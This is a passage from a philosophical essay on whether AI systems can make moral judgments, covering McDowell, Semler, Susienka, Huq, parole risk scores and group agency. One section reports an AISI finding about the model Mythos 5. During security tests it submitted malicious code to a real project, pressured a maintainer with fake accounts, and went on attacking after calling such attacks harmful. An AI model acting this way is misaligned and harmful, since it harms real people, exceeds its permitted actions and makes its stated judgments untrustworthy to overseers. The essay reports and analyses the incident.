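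Aristotle thought the best generalisations about how to act hold only for the most part, so a good person needs practical wisdom. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, developed this into an argument that no code could capture a moral outlook. However subtle the code, he argued, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to its author, even if she had not changed her mind. A kind person, for example, usually pays attention to other people's feelings. But sometimes sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights, and a really kind person has to be able to see this. On McDowell's account, a wise person notices which fact matters most in each situation, without a ranking of concerns that settles every conflict in advance. If a friend needs comforting while she is on her way to a party, she sees that this is what matters most.

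McDowell also denied that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. On his view, when a brave soldier stays at his post, his reason for staying keeps the danger from counting as a reason to run at all, rather than outweighing it. McDowell called this "silencing".

This is a serious objection to the threshold formula, in which every cost counts for something. A board member might think that bad publicity after a release should play no part in her decision, instead of adding a little to R. Designers can leave publicity out of the formula, but they can't simply leave out a consideration that matters in some cases and not in others. A logistic regression, the kind of model that TIGER's developers described, cannot represent such a consideration unless its developers add a term for the relevant combination of facts. Larger models learn such combinations from data, so silencing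 does not by itself rule out a machine making the decision.

### Learning from examples

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the claim about codes in an argument against autonomous weapons. Danaher sets it out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
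2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mostly defend the second premise, but Danaher finds the first one doubtful too. He points out that with machine learning, programmers need not state any moral principles, because they can give a machine a large set of sample cases and a statistical method for finding patterns in them.

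Language models have made this reply much stronger since 2015. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Some developers also write down principles, but these are far from a complete code that settles each case. The models still handle context well, and can explain why a joke that is harmless between old friends would be cruel at a funeral, although nobody gave them a rule for that case.

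McDowell denied that anyone could state a moral outlook in principles and then apply them mechanically. A trained model's weights are not a code in that sense, because nobody can read a set of moral principles off them. A defender of the first premise could answer that a trained model is still a program, so its billions of numerical weights are a code. But if every physical process that turns situations into responses counted as a code, the human brain would probably count too, and by the same argument people could not judge either.

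McDowell's account of moral education also supports the other side. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases without further help. McDowell thinks it is a mistake to suppose the pupil has guessed a hidden formula. Training a model on examples looks much like this kind of learning.

He would reply that a pupil, unlike a model, shares a human nature and a way of life with the teacher, so the same things strike them both as similar. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, someone who has learned to add two continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008. A model that has our examples without our lives might go wrong in the same way when cases become unfamiliar. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, mentions a recent version of this argument but does not accept that the barrier is so strong. Researchers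 can test how a model handles unfamiliar cases. For a model, as for a pupil, passing many such tests would be evidence against the worry, though no finite number of tests could rule it out.

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from good habits. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that machines could at most acquire something like the habits. They allow, for the sake of argument, that a trained system might reach the moral level of a nice teenager, who means well and does the right thing in routine situations. But they think it could not know when to break a rule, or whether honesty or kindness should come first when the two conflict. Their evidence includes a chatbot whose developers trained it to follow 19 rules, but which could not decide between them when they clashed.

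Today's models do discuss such conflicts, often sensibly. Groff and Symons could object that the answers come from probabilities learned from training examples. But Aristotle thought that young people lack practical wisdom because they have too little experience of particular cases, so learning from cases can't disqualify a judge.

Some writers still conclude that because judgment cannot be codified, machines cannot do it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that if people's ability to respond to situations could be codified, engineers would probably have coded it into machines already. They add that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might count against firing at a legitimate target. That is true, but armies don't train soldiers on every such factor either.

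### Acting for the right reasons

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even a machine that always reached the right verdict might reach it on the wrong basis. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum conceded that computers could make judicial decisions and might sometimes get them right, but said they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought people understand one another's troubles through having bodies, childhoods and relationships of their own. He therefore concluded that we ought not to give computers such tasks, even if they can perform them.

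In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning", which computers do well, from "judgment", a term he reserved for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and takes responsibility for how things actually are. Suppose a clerk's error lists a man of seventy as seventeen. A scoring model will score him as a seventeen-year-old. A board member who sees him will know that the file is wrong, and it will matter to her because she is trying to decide about him, not the file. Engineers can add a check for impossible ages, but on Smith's view the system still would not care whether its data were true of anyone. He did not object to using such systems for reckoning, but he worried that people would give them work that needs judgment, or would start to accept reckoning as good enough from one another.

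Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which does not depend on whether moral judgment can be codified. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group, but who only ever kills enemies he may lawfully kill. Most of us would object to sending him, even though he hits the same targets as a soldier with better motives. They infer that it matters whether soldiers act for the right reasons. They think a machine cannot act for reasons at all, so they see a strong objection to letting one decide whom to kill, although they accept that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

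The racist may be a poor comparison, because what disturbs us about him could be his hatred, which a machine does not have. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, they say, the objection would favour replacing them with machines. Some board members may refuse parole out of dislike for a certain sort of prisoner. A risk score involves no such dislike, though its training records may reflect other people's dislikes.

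### Can an AI system be a moral agent?

Both Smith's view and the argument about reasons assume that machines do not care about or respond to moral considerations as such. Semler examines this assumption. A moral agent, in the usual sense, is someone who can do wrong and be responsible for it. Semler argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, and that an AI system could in principle be one. On this view, existing systems fail to be moral agents for reasons other than a lack of consciousness, including how developers train them.

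After a language model has learned from text, people rank its answers. The developers use the rankings to train a preference model, like the one Sharma and colleagues tested, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The developers hope the raters will prefer the morally better answers. But if the raters had preferred sexist answers, the model would have learned to give those. Semler compares the model to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing, but his reason isn't moral, and Semler thinks all of the model's reasons are like this.

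This argument may confuse how a habit began with what it responds to now. Children also learn from praise and scolding, and a child whose parents praised cruelty might well have grown up cruel. Yet we do not conclude that every honest adult is still trying to please her parents. Semler replies that children later become able to reflect on and criticise the principles they learned, whereas pattern recognition and training on ratings do not seem to give a system this ability. Sparks similarly says that a judge must be able to step back from a goal.

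It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it can do this, because its training text is full of people reflecting on their principles. In one study Semler discusses, researchers gave GPT-4 the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to measure moral development. The model had to resolve a dilemma and pick the most important considerations, and it scored at about the level of graduate students. But the theory behind the test is well known, so the training text probably included examples of the reasoning the test rewards. In another study, models that had given a correct answer often abandoned it when a user objected with a bad argument. Hills would doubt that they had understood the answer.

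Semler's thesis, finished in January 2025, relies mostly on evidence from models of 2022 to 2024. Some of that evidence, such as the models' failures at long multiplication and logic puzzles, is no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do. But the objection about reasons doesn't depend on such failures, since a model could reason flawlessly about which answers people will like.

Semler concludes that delegating moral decisions to present systems is wrong even if their output is accurate and reliable, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. On this view, a parole board that refuses release does something to a prisoner for reasons, whereas a score that takes effect by itself is just something that happens to him. This argument resembles the constitutive claim, but it applies only to delegates that are not moral agents, so it does not rule out a human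 deputy or every possible machine. Semler also thinks that even a machine that was a moral agent should not make certain decisions if it was not conscious. Sparrow sets a stricter test, which requires a speaker to have a life that gives them moral authority.

Installing the model was itself an action, as a critic could point out, and its users had reasons for it. But as with the hospital managers and Mrs Jones, those were reasons for adopting a policy, and the users may have had no reasons that concerned this prisoner.

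### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Recent evidence suggests that a model's answers to moral questions can be a poor guide to how it acts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

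Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

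If moral judgment means reaching a conclusion and standing by it, Mythos 5 could reach the conclusion but often failed to stand by it. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers asked the question separately from letting the model act. When it attacked, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so it might have been wrong about the facts rather than indifferent to the harm. But its arguments that they were simulated were invalid, and its mistakes seem to have gone in only one direction. The Indian Express reports that it never wrongly argued that a target was real, and that it attacked just as often after the researchers changed the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

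People also talk themselves into things they would condemn if asked about them. Aristotle described people who in a sense know what they should do but fail to do it, and McDowell, following him, says desire clouds their view of the situation. We do not conclude that such people are incapable of moral judgment, so the experiments do not prove that Mythos 5 is incapable of it.

They do show why asking a system moral questions is not enough to test it. A parole board that wanted a language model to assess its files could ask the model whether remorse should count in a prisoner's favour, and would probably get a thoughtful answer. To find out whether remorse affected the model's recommendations, the board would have to give it pairs of files that differed only in the prisoner's remorse and compare the results.

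## Is a person owed a decision by another person?

Suppose the board's language model passes such a test, and its recommendations depend on remorse just as a fair-minded member's would. A prisoner it turned down could not complain that it had ignored his remorse, but he might still complain that no human being had thought about whether he should go home. He would then be claiming a right to a human decision, even if machines were excellent judges, because the right concerns what other people owe him.

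### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends a right to a decision by another person in some cases where a person's life or liberty is at stake. She argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree with it.

Her argument begins with the duties that come with roles. A doctor owes care to her own patients, and a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in his courtroom. These duties hold between particular people and exist before anyone automates a decision. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car has no such relationship with the engineers who programmed it.

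Doctors and judges also owe people recognition respect. Susienka thinks that when a decision could change the course of someone's life, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the decision for this person while aware of what it will do to their life. A judge who reads out a sentence from a screen does this only if she endorses the sentence herself. A machine cannot bear that weight for her, on this account, because it is not self-conscious and does not share people's vulnerability.

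It follows that the wrong remains even when the answer is correct. Writers on responsibility gaps mostly ask who will answer for a machine's mistakes, but this complaint can arise when there are no mistakes. If a hospital's automatic message tells a man that his wife has died, he may feel that a person should have told him, even if the message is true and tactfully worded. Susienka also considers the reply that an unbiased machine would treat all defendants as equals. She answers that it would treat them alike without any judge having recognised any of them as an equal.

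A judge may wrong a defendant by handing over a decision that is hers to make, but legislatures can change what judges decide. Louisiana's legislature took Calvin Alexander's case away from the parole board, so no board member failed in a duty to him. To argue from roles that the state wronged him, Susienka must also show that the state has to give somebody the job of considering people in his position. She holds that citizens have responsibilities for one another and that replacing judges with machines demeans the judge's role. But we accept many rules that greatly affect people's lives, such as the age at which a state pension starts, without expecting anyone to bear the weight of applying them to each person, so she has to explain why parole is different.

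### What the judge loses

Susienka thinks handing over such decisions also harms those who hand them over. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to break down when people feel their input does not matter and so lose a sense of "effective responsibility". If officials get used to passing on a machine's conclusions, they and the public may stop seeing themselves as people who can shape the rules they live under.

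A person who applies a rule to someone may also notice that the rule is bad. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Juries, for example, sometimes acquit a defendant they believe is guilty because they think the law is unjust. If Alexander had come before the Louisiana board, its members would have met a nearly blind man in a wheelchair whom the state had rated a moderate risk, and some of them might have begun to doubt the rating or the law.

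This harm falls on the judge and the public, so it cannot be the basis of the prisoner's right. The harm matters most if prisoners give up that right. Susienka accepts that people who have faced bias from the courts might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to stop them from having one. But if many people chose one, human judges would get less practice, and the public would have less reason to care how those judges decided cases.

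### Judges who could stand in the dock

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be accurate and may not mind whether a doctor or a program makes it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would be. Tasioulas thinks part of the loss is reciprocity among fellow citizens, an ideal central to the rule of law. A machine also does not share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a judge.

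Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer one possible account of this reciprocity. They expect machines to make fewer and fewer mistakes, so they look for a defence of human judgment that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be a defendant himself. Knowing this, he judges with a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict is an act of self-rule rather than something a superior imposes. A program cannot go to prison, so it cannot judge on these terms. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

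Human roles are not always reversible either. A male judge who rules on a pregnant woman's medical treatment will never be in her place, and few parole board members will ever come up for parole. Defenders of reversibility can say that the judge only needs to be subject to the same law. But the law that bars moderate-risk prisoners from a hearing would also apply to Louisiana's legislators if they went to prison. Reversibility therefore supports a human decision in each case only if there is some reason why the person who decides the case, and not just the person who makes the rule, must be subject to that rule.

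Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve without it. If its purpose is to discourage cruelty, for instance, we need it for human judges because they can be cruel to people unlike themselves, but a machine might need some other safeguard.

### A chance of mercy

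Mercy is one end that may be harder to achieve in another way. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, claim that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. A programmer can write a rule that reduces the sentences of the old and the sick, but a sick prisoner who meets its conditions is then entitled to the reduction, and mercy is usually understood as something nobody is entitled to.

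For the same reason, the legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks that mercy is a poor foundation for a right. This seems hasty. A job applicant has no right to the job, but may have a right to have somebody read the application. Similarly, a prisoner could have a right to come before someone able to show mercy, without a right to receive it.

### Punishment as a message

The philosopher Antony Duff's theory of punishment may explain why criminal cases differ from decisions about pensions. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), Duff argued that punishment should communicate to an offender the censure his crime deserves, and try to persuade him to repent and make amends. A political community addresses this message to one of its own members. The offender should be able to answer, which is one reason a court calls him to account at trial instead of just establishing the facts.

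If Duff is right, a criminal sentence is like an apology in that it has to come from someone who can mean it. An opponent could reply that communities often express themselves without a speaker. A camera records a speeding car, a fine arrives by post, and few people think this violates the driver's dignity. But the fine doesn't work very well as censure, and many drivers treat it as a price. We might not want people to think of a prison sentence that way.

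The theory applies less clearly to parole. A board that refuses to release a man because he is dangerous isn't necessarily blaming him, just as a doctor doesn't blame a patient she quarantines. But parole boards also ask whether a prisoner has changed, and in Duff's view this is where the community hears his reply. Tyrone Charles used his hearing in Louisiana to apologise. A prisoner denied a hearing because of his score has nobody from the state to whom he can express the remorse he may feel.

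### Dignity and machines that kill

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, applied the argument from dignity to weapons. As the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he reported in 2013 on robots that could select and attack targets without further human intervention. He thought letting them decide whom to kill might be wrong even if they complied with the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a human being ought to make that decision and take responsibility for each life lost. In later work he said that killing people with such weapons means treating them as objects, and that the victims have no chance to appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side.

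But a soldier killed by a shell in his trench has no such chance either, and the gunner may know nothing about him except his position. So either much of ordinary warfare violates dignity in the same way, or dignity requires only that a person decided to use lethal force. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon might meet that requirement.

Susienka borrows from this literature but thinks her own cases are different. Soldiers often have no time to deliberate, and their role does not oblige them to care for the enemy. A judge has both the time and the duty, so an argument that is doubtful on the battlefield could still succeed in a courtroom.

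### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against such a right, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it. Huq was responding in part to European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain wholly automated decisions.

Huq argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose a system's objective, select its training data and maintain it. A right to a human decision must therefore be a right to have a person involved at a particular time, after the system has classified someone. Huq doubts that the timing should matter so much. But it does matter if Mrs Jones is owed a person's consideration, because nobody could have considered her before her case came up. The hospital managers who installed the system to allocate beds had never heard of her.

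Huq also questions whether a person's decision shows more respect than a machine's. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her. She might find an impersonal program less humiliating. On the wish to take part in the decision, he notes that most defendants let a lawyer speak for them, and concludes that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement.

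His main objection is that human review can do harm. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells. Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that if people like her can appeal to a human being, as it seems obvious they should, people whom the system was right to refuse will appeal too, and reviewers will not always be able to tell the difference.

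An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake. Of those 100, 60 appeal, and so do 240 of the other 900. If the reviewers get three-quarters of the appeals right, they correct 45 mistakes and wrongly reverse 60 sound refusals:

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly refused** | 100 | 55 |
| **Wrongly accepted** | 0 | 60 |
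| **Total errors** | 100 | 115 |

The appeals have increased the number of errors, but as with the parole threshold, the total harm also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as wrongly granting one, the total harm falls from 200 units to 170.

Huq thinks people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He wants regular audits of the whole system instead of a human being to review each complaint. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he describes this right as a claim to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument more than a claim to a correct decision. A good system could misjudge someone without necessarily wronging them, just as a fair trial can end in a mistaken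 conviction.

### People like me

Susienka objects to judging people with a statistical model that uses such things as their zip code and their parents' actions. She says she deserves "a judgment about my case" rather than a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. She also says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That cannot be quite right, because a patient who learns that nine in ten people survive an operation has learned something about her own prospects.

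Huq points out that human judgment also relies on generalisations, and that designers can give a model evidence about the individual. But he thinks statistics are sometimes the wrong kind of evidence, and explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A passer-by believes the screen is blue because it looks blue, and its absent owner believes it is blue because of the odds. If it wasn't blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the passer-by may have faulty eyesight. Only the passer-by's belief depended on what was on the screen. Huq allows that this difference may matter when a court blames someone for a past act, but he thinks statistics are good enough for predictions, and he counts bail and parole decisions as predictions.

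This classification is doubtful. Tasioulas objects to treating a bail decision as only a prediction, because a court should also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. A parole board has at least as many things to consider.

Huq himself says that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly say that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that relying too much on what can be quantified changes the nature of the decision.

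Huq and Susienka disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq rejects a right to a human decision where a machine is a suitable decision-maker, while Susienka defends that right for moral decisions, most of which Huq would not give to machines anyway. But his restriction depends on what machines can do. If they became good at moral questions, he would have no reason to keep it, whereas she would still want a human being to decide. A prisoner could claim both a right to a well-calibrated score and a right to have a person decide what to do about it.

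### A hurried hearing

A right to a human decision would be worth little if any human decision satisfied it. Suppose a board member with forty files to get through before lunch glances at a prisoner's offence and writes "refused". She has not borne the moral weight of the decision, so by Susienka's standard she has failed the prisoner. He is therefore owed a person's attention, which having a human decision-maker makes possible but does not guarantee.

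Perhaps an institution can show respect in other ways. It can let the prisoner see the evidence and speak at a hearing, give him reasons, and correct its mistakes. People who design such procedures with care are taking prisoners seriously, as an architect takes wheelchair users seriously by including a ramp, although she will never meet most of them. Many prisoners might reasonably prefer these procedures, with a machine making the decision, to the member with forty files.

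Still, a hearing does more than gather information. A prisoner who describes what he did and says he is sorry wants someone to take it in. A program could record his words and give them the right weight in its calculation, but on Susienka's view nobody would be there to take them in. She could accept all the procedures and ask for an attentive person as well. Parole boards could provide one more easily than a benefits agency with millions of claims. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people admit what they are giving up, and she wants public deliberation to settle which decisions are too important to leave to AI.

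### What people say they want

"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people rated hypothetical proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, participants rated AI proceedings with these features as no less fair than human proceedings without them.

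Their participants seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI judge would let the parties speak, or understand their point of view, mattered less. This counts against the idea that people want recognition above all, and it suggests the preference could weaken as machines improve. But the participants were rating imaginary cases, and someone about to go to prison might care about other things.

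People also distinguish between deciding what is right and enforcing a rule that someone else has made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, studied this in companies, not courts. In one experiment, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Half read that it had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to check that it kept to them, and the other half that it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. They then moved a slider to show whether a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would produce more ethical results, where 0 meant Everett and 100 meant Evalu8:

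| | Checking compliance | Deciding the standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Average preference for the AI** | 46.9 | 34.5 |
| **Said AI lacks ulterior motives** | 35% | 18% |
| **Said moral matters need a human** | 33% | 52% |

Both averages are on the human side of the midpoint, so participants did not prefer the AI even as a compliance checker. In four earlier experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people responded better to companies that used an AI for this job. But the human alternative was typically one of the company's own executives, who were rewarded for profit, so participants may have been reacting more to the conflict of interest than to the AI.

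Prisoners might similarly find a score attractive if they suspect that board members refuse parole to avoid bad publicity. The results also suggest that the public might accept a machine that checks whether a prisoner has completed his minimum sentence, but not one that decides how much his remorse should count.

What people want is not the same as what they are owed. Huq mentions that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program for locating defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer. These decisions were about pipes, which are not owed recognition respect. By contrast, Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that this shows how little people now trust one another.

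The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI, and Huq thinks that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children. If so, part of the insult would disappear, because insult depends partly on convention. A future prisoner might not mind being refused by a machine. But he would still have nobody to show him mercy, and Duff's question about who would hear the prisoner's reply would remain.

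## Do institutions already reach verdicts that no person has made?

A prisoner who wants a person to decide his case usually gets a board instead. Its members vote, and a rule turns their votes into a verdict. The constitutive claim, that a moral judgment has to come from one person who reaches it and stands by it, therefore looks too strong. It implies that parole boards, juries and appeal courts cannot make moral judgments, which hardly anyone believes.

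A board's judgment is usually what most of its members judge, but the two can differ even on a board of three.

### Three members and two conditions

Suppose the law tells a board to grant parole if, and only if, the prisoner is genuinely remorseful and presents a low risk. The members have read the same file and disagree about it:

| | Genuine remorse? | Low risk? | Parole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
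| **Member B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes directly on parole, it refuses by two to one. If the chair instead takes a vote on each condition and then applies the law, the board finds the man remorseful and low-risk, each by two to one, so it has to release him. Both procedures are ordinary, and no member has contradicted herself.

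The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this pattern in courts with several judges. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that decides on the basis of shared reasons can run into it. In one of his examples, workers voting on a safety measure reach a conclusion that every one of them rejects. The same can happen to the parole board if there is a third condition, that the prisoner has somewhere safe to live. B and C think he does, but A disagrees. Each member now thinks one condition is unmet, so all three would refuse parole. But each condition still has a two-to-one majority, so a board that votes on the conditions will grant it.

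The board could avoid this by voting only on the outcome. But in the original case, it would then refuse a man whom most members consider remorseful and most consider safe. Moen points out in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that a group whose judgments are inconsistent in this way fails to give a reason for its decision. B can tell the prisoner he is too dangerous, and C can tell him he is not really sorry, but the board has outvoted each of them on that point.

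The problem also arises over time. A board might decide in March that finishing a certain course is enough to show remorse, and in June that a score under 20 means low risk. In September, the board considers a man who has finished the course and scored 15, and most members want to refuse him. To refuse him, they must abandon one of their policies or contradict them.

### Groups as agents

Pettit thinks any group with a lasting purpose will come under pressure to be consistent, since nobody takes a group seriously if it keeps contradicting itself. To stay consistent, it will often have to follow its earlier judgments even where most members now disagree with them. He and the philosopher Christian List proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected, no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers to all of them, whatever the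 members think.

Pettit infers that a group which keeps its judgments consistent is an agent in its own right. It forms judgments, acts on them and revises them. These judgments can differ from what every member thinks, so they are not just shorthand for the members' opinions. He does not believe in a collective consciousness, and he accepts that a group has no senses of its own and has opinions only on matters connected with its purpose. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, adds that some organised groups can bear responsibility that cannot be reduced to that of their members. This might close some responsibility gaps.

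A sceptic could say that the board with three conditions has no opinion about whether the man should go home, because its members judged only the conditions and the verdict followed by a rule. But this does not save the strict form of the constitutive claim. If Pettit is right, a moral judgment need not be any individual's, and if the sceptic is right, a public body can properly decide whether a man goes home without anyone having judged whether he should.

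Neither answer implies that a risk model judges. The board's verdict is based entirely on people's judgments about this prisoner, whereas a model works from records and weights. List does see a parallel between group agents and AI. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, says he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers make it moral or somebody agrees to take on the liability. It argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that a liability agreement can fill a gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

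### Sentencing by table

Sentencing guidelines are an older way of fixing part of a judgment in advance. US federal judges used to give very different sentences for similar crimes, and in 1984 Congress created a commission to write guidelines for them. From 1987 a judge worked out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from 1 to 6, and looked up the sentencing range in a table. At offence level 20, someone with little or no record faced 33 to 41 months, and someone in the highest category faced 70 to 87. Judges could leave the range only in limited circumstances. One judge, J. Lawrence Irving, resigned in 1990 because he could not in conscience keep imposing the sentences the law required.

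The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005) to protect the right to a jury trial, not because it thought a sentence must be the judge's own. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, for which the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months, given his record. The judge then found that he had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to between 30 years and life, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial when they raised a sentence based on facts that no jury had found. Judges must still calculate the range, but they may now depart from it if they give reasons.

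*Booker* resembles the parole board's vote. Five justices held that the binding guidelines were unconstitutional, and a different majority of five chose to make them advisory instead of having juries find the extra facts. Only Ruth Bader Ginsburg was in both majorities, so each of the other eight justices disagreed with one of the ruling's two parts. The ruling has governed federal sentencing ever since.

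Even the binding guidelines left more to a person than Louisiana's rule about risk scores does. The commission had judged only types of crime, and a judge who had heard the case still found the facts and chose a sentence within the range. After *Booker*, she could also decide that the range was wrong for this defendant.

### Somebody to ask

A defender of personal judgment can reply that each member of the board has judged something and can explain it. The prisoner can ask A why she believes in his remorse, and C why he doesn't. Where all three would have refused parole, nobody can explain why the man ought to go home, but each member can still defend their own findings and their decision to vote on the conditions. The members can also see the result before it takes effect, and if they all think it is wrong, they have good reason to reconsider their findings. Pettit allows for this, since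 a group can restore consistency by giving up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. A formula that combined the votes and released the prisoner automatically would remove the chance to reconsider.

People can each answer for a part of a decision without anyone answering for the whole. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought this was typical of bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody". *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), from the Hannah Arendt Center, explains that under such rule thousands of people do their assigned duties and no one is ultimately responsible. In an essay that The New York Review of Books reprinted, Arendt calls it "a tyranny without a tyrant". In a passage from *On Violence* quoted in The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* (2013), she argues that if tyranny is government that does not have to give an account of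 itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one left to ask for an account.

Calvin Alexander's case in Louisiana fits this description. The legislators, the developers of the score and whoever sent him the letter could each have explained what they did, but none of them had decided that Alexander should not get a hearing.

Arendt did not think that such a system excuses the people who work in it. In 1964, after the controversy over her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, she gave the lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (republished 2023). She valued courts because they try people rather than systems or historical trends. A functionary stands accused because "even a functionary is still a human being" (quoted in WIST, 2021). The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that she condemned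 the theory that an official is only a cog as moral evasion. She also rejected collective guilt, because "where all are guilty, no one is."

She was speaking of whole nations, most of whose members had not decided anything together, so her remark need not conflict with List's view. He is concerned with organised groups, and he holds them responsible in addition to their members. Her warning still applies to boards. If "the board decided" is the only answer a prisoner can get, the members are using the group to avoid answering for their own part in the decision.

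### Ethics sinks

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) think Rule by Nobody results from bad organisation and is not an inevitable result of handing decisions to machines. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people mistakenly treat something, such as an AI system, as able to bear it. In their view, ethics sinks result from how people choose to design the technology and the institution that uses it.

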